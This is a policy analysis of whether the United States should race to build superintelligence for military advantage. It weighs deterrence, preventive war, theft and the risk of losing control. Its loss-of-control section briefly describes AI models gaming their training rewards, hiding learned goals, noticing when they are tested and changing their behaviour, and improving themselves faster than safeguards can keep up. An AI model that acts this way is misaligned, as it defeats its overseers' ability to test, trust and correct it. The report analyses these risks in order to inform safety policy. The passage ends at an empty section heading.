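# Should the United States Build Superintelligence for Military Advantage? Security, Safety and Economic Competitiveness

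## What is being decided, and what the terms mean

Superintelligence is a possible future form of artificial intelligence that would be far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including weapons research and military planning. Nobody has built it, but several companies intend to. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) names Meta in the United States, Alibaba in China, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans no other product.

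The United States must decide whether to reach superintelligence as fast as it can for military advantage, or to slow the part of AI development that leads there. Either course would also affect the American economy, and much of the disagreement is about what those effects would be. In Washington the subject usually comes up as an argument about China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Donald Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they think a race could end in war, or in people losing control of the technology.

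### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Authors set different thresholds. Rendall and colleagues use "the most competent humans" as their standard and note that a few writers believe AGI already exists. The 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and forecasts have since shifted to earlier dates. Superintelligence is AI more capable than AGI, perhaps as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs. Companies hope to reach superintelligence by improving their frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

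On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence", and over Thanksgiving he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. This official usage includes ordinary chatbots, so a promise to lead the world in "Super Intelligence" may mean only a promise to lead in AI. The military argument needs the stricter meaning because it concerns AI that could disarm a nuclear power, which ordinary chatbots are not expected to do.

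People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI usually argue that AI would take over AI research. An AGI could by definition do most of a researcher's work, and a company could run many copies of it. Those copies would find better training methods, the next model would be a better researcher, and progress would no longer depend on how fast people can think. It would still depend on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, though AI might ease that limit too by designing better chips and helping factories make more of them. Rendall and colleagues see an arguable early stage of this loop in the coding agents AI engineers already rely on. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice. If the loop is strong, Amadori and colleagues explain, a small lead at the start of the race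 would keep widening until nobody could close it, whereas a weak loop would not widen a lead of a few months.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. The holder could, for instance, disable an enemy's missiles and command systems with little harm to itself. Fear of such an advantage could be dangerous even if nobody ever attained it, because a state that expected to lose its deterrent might try a preventive attack, which is a strike or sabotage meant to stop a rival in time. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it.

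Experts disagree about which of these outcomes to expect. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first country to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power, and an "extinction doctrine", the view that people will lose control of it. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators could keep it under control. A looser group, described under the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over much human work without upsetting the military balance or ending civilisation. On this view, racing to build superintelligence would not bring a decisive military advantage, though it might bring large economic gains.

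Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to be first, and accepting less time for safety work. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities while AI development continues, by limiting training methods or inputs such as compute. A moratorium is a halt to the development of superintelligence, by agreement or by law, usually until developers meet stated safety conditions. Pacing requires a way to measure speed. *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed using the "perplexity" of its models in the first stage of training, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies could in principle publish that number and agree on how fast it may fall.

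### Three goals under one phrase

"Winning the AI race" can mean at least three things: building the first superintelligence, having the stronger military, or having the stronger economy. In a single sentence of the administration's July 2025 AI strategy, quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, Trump moves from one meaning to another, saying that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power, spark entirely new industries", and change how people live and work.

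Reaching superintelligence first and building a stronger military are separate goals. Reaching superintelligence first would be a single event, and it would bring military dominance only if the loop of AI research proved strong and the winner kept control of its system. A country can strengthen its military before then, depending on its chips and how its armed forces use existing models. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports a congressional commission's 2026 finding that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI. The commission judged that China still has much less computing power available than the United States, mainly because of American export restrictions.

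The economic contest is different because it depends largely on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. A country could own the world's most capable model and still lose customers to the second-best. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Customers choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and the committee found no American open-weight model that competes at the same price and performance. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that a follower can catch up cheaply.

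A government's goals can also conflict. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such sales would earn money for an American company but also give Chinese developers the compute they lack. Nvidia says it has since halted the shipments.

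### Five options

The positions in the debate reduce to five courses of action, which governments can combine.

1. Race. The United States removes obstacles to AI development and gets to superintelligence as soon as it can, doing whatever safety work the schedule allows.

2. Build a lead and then spend it on safety. The lead here is the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. The United States hurries for now, then slows down near the dangerous stage and uses those months for testing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in a series of 2024 essays that Amadori and colleagues quote, would spend the lead on a bargain as well: once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for non-proliferation and safety rules. Either version works only if the leader knows how far ahead it is and does in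 fact slow down.

3. Hold back alone. The United States slows its own frontier development whatever China does, and gives up some or all of its lead.

4. Hold back jointly with China. Each country slows on condition that the other does, so each needs some means of checking. Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed that AI needs safety measures, according to a headline in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, which is a long way short of agreeing to slow down.

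5. Forgo superintelligence and develop narrower AI. American companies go on building systems for particular kinds of work, such as drug design, logistics or air defence, and do not try to build a general system that outperforms people at everything. Pacing would delay superintelligence, whereas this course has no date on which the building resumes.

Rendall and colleagues favour a mixture in which the United States improves safety on its own while seeking cooperation. Official policy is closest to the first option, with voluntary safety measures added in autumn 2026.

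### What the government has decided so far

Private companies, not the government, build frontier models in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train them, largely on chips that Nvidia designs. Whether the United States should build superintelligence is therefore, in practice, a question about what the government should fund, permit, buy or forbid.

The best-known proposal to change that arrangement came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The commission can recommend laws but not make them. In its 2024 report, it urged Congress to establish "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The US government ran the original Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, so the comparison implied public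 funding and control on a very large scale.

The commission's attention seems to have moved since then. When two commissioners discussed the 2025 report in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, the topics listed were economic statecraft, supply chains, quantum software and synthetic biology. The AI chapter in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) concerns China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the AI proposals among that report's 30 recommendations. The commission wants independent security assessments before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not take manufacturing capacity that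 the United States needs. Neither the ChinaTalk discussion nor the Radio Free Asia summary includes a Manhattan Project for AGI. Since neither is a complete list of recommendations, they are better evidence of a change in emphasis than of a formal retreat.

The administration's strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, was published on 23 July 2025. Its opening text, reproduced on Ernest Chiang's website, calls it a "national security imperative" for the United States to hold an "unquestioned and unchallenged" position in the world. The plan pursues this mostly by commercial means. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it: one to speed up data centre construction, one to promote exports of American AI, and one to restrict federal agencies to language models that meet a standard of accuracy and ideological neutrality (Akin Gump, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action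 Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). Another order, on 2 June 2026, directed the government to work with companies on hardening information systems against attack and protecting American technology from theft (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

By September 2026 the argument had shifted to whether companies should slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that during the month Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'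 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord's signatories agreed to deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that January date to review compliance. These commitments cover how a company monitors its models, but do not limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build it.

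On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its job is to coordinate federal efforts so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is not a research laboratory, despite its name, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, though the White House can extend the work.

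In an interview relayed by Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, Clayton said of the race that "the risk of not being first is high" and argued that being first would better position the country to deal with the dangers. Officials said the force would leave risk management mainly to industry. The Justice Department announced a companion task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a way to coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse.

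Congress may want something stricter. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and the new members take office in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to bring the loop of AI research under federal law. Companies would have to disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Leaders of both parties in the House also support using the annual defence bill to limit chip exports, and one draft would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Republicans and Democrats agree more readily on holding China back than on slowing American companies. Trump has rejected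 calls for new regulation, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.

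## The case for building superintelligence first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the fullest version of the case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to become superintelligent soon after it can do AI research. Its owner would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, each cleverer than the best people, and could make decades of military progress in a few years. He argues that no other military could resist that owner, even with nuclear weapons. Because China could build superintelligence first and would be dangerous if it did, he concludes that the United States must get there first, with enough of a lead to slow down near the end and make the technology safe.

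### Decades of military progress in a few years

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, with about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner estimates that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

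Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, and the coalition had spent years making its guided bombs and stealth aircraft and training people to use them. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would need factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions. The armed forces would have to make thousands more decisions before they could fight with it. The people making all these decisions want different things and know things the designer does not, so a cleverer designer would not remove the delay.

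Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would also solve robotics, speeding up production as well as research. He allows that many frictions could slow this down. But existing factories would have to build the first robot factories, which makes an overwhelming arsenal within months much less plausible than one within a decade. When he argues that a lead of only months could be enough, he relies mostly on methods of attack that need less manufacturing, such as hacking, biological weapons and small drones sent to kill an enemy's leaders.

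The speed-up in research is uncertain. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies believe models will keep improving predictably with more data and compute, and that if they are right, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. He adds that this is "not a given" and that other researchers are more sceptical.

### The argument in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down but still thinks the United States must stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes three steps, ranging from outside evaluators working inside AI companies to coordination with authoritarian governments. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he acknowledges the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down on their own, which in effect means they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

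That limit may be tight. Amodei believes that companies could greatly reduce the danger if they spent an extra year or two on safety research before models reach critical levels of capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only about six or seven months behind the United States. If that is right and China kept its pace, the United States could not delay a year without losing its lead. To stay ahead, it would have to widen the lead beforehand, or its slowdown would have to slow China too.

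Ben Buchanan, who advised President Joe Biden on AI, has also argued for building a lead and then using it for safety. A country can build a lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival, and advocates of this strategy focus much of their effort on slowing China. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in limits on its Chinese competitors, so the claim should be checked, but that interest is not a reason to dismiss it. If the claim is true, export controls could lengthen the lead without requiring any American company to cut its safety work.

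A lead over China would not give any American company a lead over its American rivals. In an interview with ChinaTalk after the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases of early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier, and one in China. Unless the American companies slow down together, each has a reason to use the months meant for safety to compete with the others. Amodei proposes that they coordinate, but concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

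Aschenbrenner is more pessimistic about agreement with China. He considers a safety treaty fanciful because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He says nuclear arms control was stable in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. He would like the United States to have a two-year lead and thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. The country might need to pause for six months during the speed-up, or move a large share of its compute to safety research. His plan is for it to get far enough ahead that it could do either and stay ahead, and then offer China terms. The plan is weakest before the offer, when China would see itself losing and might consider a preventive attack. He acknowledges that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous".

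American officials tend to make the simpler argument that any delay gives China time to catch up. Kumari reports that Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that the United States cannot risk losing its lead. But if the United States can never spare a month, it will keep racing however large its lead grows, and never use that lead to slow down for safety.

Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, gives a different reason for speed in the same collection as Fearon. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. A government in that position assumes the worst, builds up its forces and may strike before it falls behind. The United States and the Soviet Union faced similar uncertainty from 1945 to 1962, and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the period before AGI. AGI could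 then make deterrence more stable by helping leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Her argument does little to support a secret race to build a weapon. She assumes governments can track each other's progress through signs such as published test results and compute use, and she concedes that a country that disclosed its work while its rival hid its own would be at a disadvantage. She also expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years and treats it mainly as a forecasting tool. If AGI could disarm a nuclear power, as Aschenbrenner believes, building it faster would only bring the crisis sooner.

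### How AI might overcome a nuclear deterrent

Advocates often compare AI with nuclear weapons, and Drexel notes in *Promethean Rivalry* that world leaders increasingly suggest AI's effect may be even more profound. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more careful about how AI would turn into power. He describes five channels in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, as summarised in Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026): faster growth and greater productive capacity, more influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, the risk of losing control of the systems, and wider political effects. Stokes argues that having AGI first would not automatically bring supremacy, because a government would still have to turn it into output, influence and military strength, and could lose power if it lost control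 of the systems.

To dominate China, the United States would also have to neutralize China's nuclear weapons. Fearon illustrates the difficulty with North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. In a world without nuclear weapons, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power. Today the United States cannot safely invade it, because some North Korean weapons might survive the attack and destroy cities. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after an attack a second-strike capability. To overcome it, an attacker has to destroy practically all of the enemy's weapons before they are launched or stop practically all of them afterwards.

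Cyberattack is the quickest way this might happen. Aschenbrenner imagines hacking that could shut down the armed forces of any country without superintelligence. But the systems that control nuclear weapons are already largely air-gapped (physically separated from outside networks), and Fearon thinks governments could separate them much more strictly. For the links that must use radio, he suggests strong encryption combined with random codes printed on paper. Even a successful attack on communications would work only for a time, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

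Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* goes further, stating that AI would have no reliable way around an air gap. That may be too confident, because Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that were not connected to the internet. But Stuxnet damaged only some centrifuges at one plant, while a disarming attack would have to work on every important system at nearly the same time.

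Finding submarines and mobile missiles is a more serious possibility, because they survive by staying hidden. OpenAI has considered what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so that a decade brought a century's worth of military science. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. Aschenbrenner also describes millions of mouse-sized drones that would slip into enemy territory and sabotage missiles on the ground.

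Fearon answers that the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons, and destroy them all at about the same time. If a country had 100 hidden launchers and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all 100 would be only about 37 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.99 percent on each. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions, so a leader would have little reason to trust an AI's estimate of the odds.

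The defender could also make its submarines harder to find. Decoys are cheap compared with submarines, and Fearon cites the strategist Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine the data from so many sensors if the enemy is trying to deceive the sensors. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

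The best reply on Aschenbrenner's side is that such measures take time. If AI improves detection within months, a navy that takes ten years to respond will be too late. But the attacker would also need time to build and place its sensors, and governments can start on decoys and air gaps before superintelligence exists. Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against current forces, and that the rush to make those forces secure again could be costly and dangerous. His conclusion holds for countries that keep their weapons well hidden and spread out, but a country with a few launchers in known places would be much more exposed.

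Missile defence against nuclear weapons needs to be close to perfect. Aschenbrenner cites a recent success in which Israel and its partners reportedly intercepted 99 percent of 300 missiles launched by Iran. At that rate three would get through, which Israel could bear if they carried conventional warheads, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. He expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every missile, which might raise the interception rate.

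An enemy could, however, adapt to missile defences. Fearon lists hypersonic weapons that change course unpredictably, decoys, and nuclear devices smuggled into the country in advance. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater. Good missile defences could therefore lead enemies to attack through ports and across borders instead of by air.

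Superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody has thought of. Aschenbrenner mentions weapons of mass destruction a thousand times more destructive than today's, and germs designed to kill on command. Greater destructive power alone would not change deterrence, because it would not disarm an enemy who can already destroy cities. But he also raises the possibility of disabling every nuclear weapon from a distance, which would remove an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Fearon objects that it becomes impossible to discuss policy if superintelligence may do anything the laws of physics allow. He adds that nobody could then trust even their own government with such powers, so racing to acquire them would make little sense. He thinks the more likely danger from AI-assisted weapons research is that small groups will get biological and chemical weapons.

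The last route is industrial output. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy becomes almost fourteen times as large in a decade. Such a country could afford billions of drones and would win most wars of attrition. But it would still struggle to get its way against a nuclear-armed country, as the much richer United States does with North Korea. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

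On present evidence, the claim that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent is weak, although nobody can rule it out for a technology that does not exist. Fearon's argument also applies to the American deterrent. If China built superintelligence first, American submarines, bombers and missiles would pose the same problem for China. The United States might lose a great deal of influence and wealth by coming second, but the survival of the free world, which Aschenbrenner thinks is at stake, would be much less likely to depend on who came first.

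### Whether China is racing, and what it would do if it won

China does not currently pursue AGI as a formally defined national goal, according to Stokes. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports his finding that some Chinese companies and institutions name it as a long-term aim, and that the fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths towards it. China also invests heavily in robotics and in AI that acts in the physical world, which some researchers see as another route to general intelligence. In 2024, Aschenbrenner claimed that Beijing would mobilise once it understood what was coming, and that the United States should prepare for a full Chinese effort.

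That may be prudent, but a large American programme could persuade Beijing to mobilise, and American intelligence might be slow to find out. Stokes points out that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because data centres, chips and skilled engineers all have civilian uses and do not prove that a secret project exists. This is a problem for any plan to use a lead for safety work, since the leader has to know how far behind the follower is.

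Advocates also assume that a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robot police would never rebel and lie detection could expose any dissenter. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government can repress its own people without being a danger to other countries. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know China's intentions and bases his case on the record of dictators and on Beijing's stated aims for Taiwan. His best argument is that democracies can correct their mistakes, whereas nobody could correct a power that cannot be removed. This argument does not depend on predicting an invasion, but it also applies to an American president or company with sole control of superintelligence.

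### Whether the lead would last

A decisive lead is worth little if the follower can copy it. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their methods. He thought someone could explain the essential recipe for a model in a one-hour call. China might also steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use the copy to start its own loop of AI research. If it took fewer precautions, it could then overtake the United States. On these premises, racing before the laboratories are secure would help China take the lead, and Aschenbrenner puts securing them ahead of almost everything else.

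Preventing break-ins does not protect models that companies sell to the public. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals need not break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can use distillation to copy the publicly released models underneath them. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. Besides distillation, these companies benefit from stolen secrets, published research and methods that American companies have already shown to work.

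Advocates reply that a country that steals a model does not get the computers it runs on. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. A country that stole the model but had a ninth of the compute would have a much smaller AI workforce.

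Aschenbrenner was less sure that this advantage would hold. He noted in 2024 that China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States has, and he thought its chips were only two to three times worse per dollar. Export restrictions have since kept China short of compute, so the advantage is more durable than he feared, as long as the restrictions stay in place.

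Parrack and Aschenbrenner measure different things, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds this problem throughout the debate. He asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter in a war. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

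The advocates' answer works only if the feedback loop in AI research is strong enough for a few months' lead to outweigh other kinds of strength. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that if progress leads to superintelligence, a narrow lead could be decisive and very large investments in the frontier make sense. If AI instead excels at some things, does poorly at others and eventually runs into limits, a narrow lead would bring useful advantages without ending the contest. Nobody can yet tell which of these will happen, so nobody can say how much military power a lead of a few months would bring.

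### How much narrower AI would give

AI well short of superintelligence can already change battles. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. He expects further advances in AI to help most by making targeting faster and more accurate and by helping to break into the computer systems an enemy needs to fight. If only one side could break into its enemy's systems while keeping its own secure, its conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a time.

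This could matter most to the United States in a conflict over Taiwan. China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion, and Fearon notes that those forces are already vulnerable to missiles. His remedies are mostly old, such as moving launchers around, relying more on submarines and keeping spare means of communication. AI would make them more urgent, and the side that adopted AI sooner could have an important advantage until the other caught up.

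Such tools probably favour the defender once both sides have them. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons will find and hit them. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* likewise describes a period of "defensive dominance in several domains", in which armed forces find it harder to control the air and the sea. That is good for a country that mainly wants to stop China from taking Taiwan, but not for one that wants to dominate every rival.

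Much of the benefit of building superintelligence first depends on the armed forces and the factories that supply them. Fearon suggests that AI's most important military effect may be to favour whoever uses it to make weapons production far more efficient, and that this is largely a matter of politics and organisation. National Defense University (2025) argues that the United States needs institutional change and stronger partnerships as well as better AI. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) calls leadership at the frontier "essential but insufficient". Private companies and universities will make most of the discoveries, and these will soon reach rivals, so the government has little time to turn each one into a working defence.

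Narrower AI therefore offers most of the military gains that anyone can now describe with confidence, including better air defence, logistics, targeting and production, but not a way to disarm China. It would also be a poor substitute for superintelligence if Aschenbrenner is right and China builds it while the United States holds back. The boundary between narrower and general systems is also hard to draw. Elbaum points out that the Pentagon already builds on general frontier models, so a government that chose narrower systems would still have to decide how capable to let the underlying models become.

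## The case against racing for it

Someone can agree with Aschenbrenner about the power of superintelligence and still oppose a race to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs that usually lead people to favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If both are true, the paper argues, a race would give China a reason to attack the American project before it was finished, make loss of control more likely, and leave American democracy at the mercy of whoever ran the system. The United States would have to avoid all three dangers to gain anything from the race.

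Rendall and colleagues also warn that the United States might lose the race. At most one country can win, and American racing could push China to compete harder than it otherwise would.

### Why a race could start a war

A Chinese government that put survival first would try to stop a project that could disable its nuclear forces. Katzke and Futerman think China might launch a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories, using hacking, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. The United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but Chinese leaders might doubt that it would do so over some data centres. They would weigh a risk of nuclear war against what they saw as the certain loss of their country's security.

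Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might fail to realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide its progress, but this would be hard because the work needs enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Or China might believe it could win the race and see no need to attack. That would require a very close race, in which neither country could stop to work on safety without falling behind.

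The plan to build a lead and use it to work on safety therefore has a problem whether or not China can steal American models. Theft would shrink the lead, but if theft is impossible, China may see force as its only remaining option. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level would stop a determined effort by the most capable governments. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three. For now, theft looks easier than war, which makes an attack less likely but the lead less valuable.

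Rendall and colleagues have doubts about preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they may not be able to destroy a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more dangerous.

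A race could cause a war that neither government planned. It would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might even let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each conclude that they were the stronger side. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, leaders who wrongly believed their missiles were vulnerable might be quicker to launch them.

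### Why haste makes loss of control more likely

Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results they want. The reward only approximates what they intend, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn it, as some of the incidents of 2026 showed. A model that behaves well in training may also have learned a goal that leads it to behave differently elsewhere, and tests do not always reveal this. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

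Finding such faults takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask what would happen if racing made AI develop twice as fast. Researchers would have half as long to study each new model, or use it for safety work, before a more capable one replaced it. By the time AI reached any given level of capability, they would have done less safety research than at the slower pace.

Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need advanced models, because findings about weak models may not apply to strong ones and future models could do much of the safety research themselves. This is a good argument against slowing down too early, but a race would also shorten the time researchers have with the strong models. A company could try to make up for this by assigning more AI researchers to safety, but if a rival were close behind, it would be tempted to have them build the next model instead.

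Racing also makes safety tests less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable system stays below the level of capability the developer knows how to handle. A test can show that a system is near that level, but this prevents harm only if the developer then stops. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, or of methods that work only up to a certain level of capability. If a company cannot stop because its rivals would overtake it, much of the research meant to make racing safe loses its value.

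The danger would be greatest once AI took over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade's development would take a year. Safeguards that worked at the start of the year might fail by the end, and nobody could rehearse the later stages without risking disaster. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe people would probably lose control of this process if they ran it at full speed with today's best safeguards.

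That is their judgement, and nobody can yet measure the risk. In the 2023 expert survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

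Katzke and Futerman argue that the probability of losing control must be higher if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage than if it would not, though they do not estimate it. To leave every rival behind, a system would probably have to improve very quickly, because rivals could copy or interrupt slower progress. But a system is hardest to control when it improves quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country gains a decisive advantage only if somebody there remains in control of the system, so the risk of losing control also makes that advantage less likely.

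Some of the work that would make superintelligence safer is political, and faster computers would do little to speed it up. Legislators need time to pass laws, governments to negotiate, and the public to find out what companies are doing. A race would shorten that time and encourage companies to keep their work secret. The political work would be needed even if the system were perfectly obedient, because people could still use it to seize power or start a war.

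### Who would control it at home

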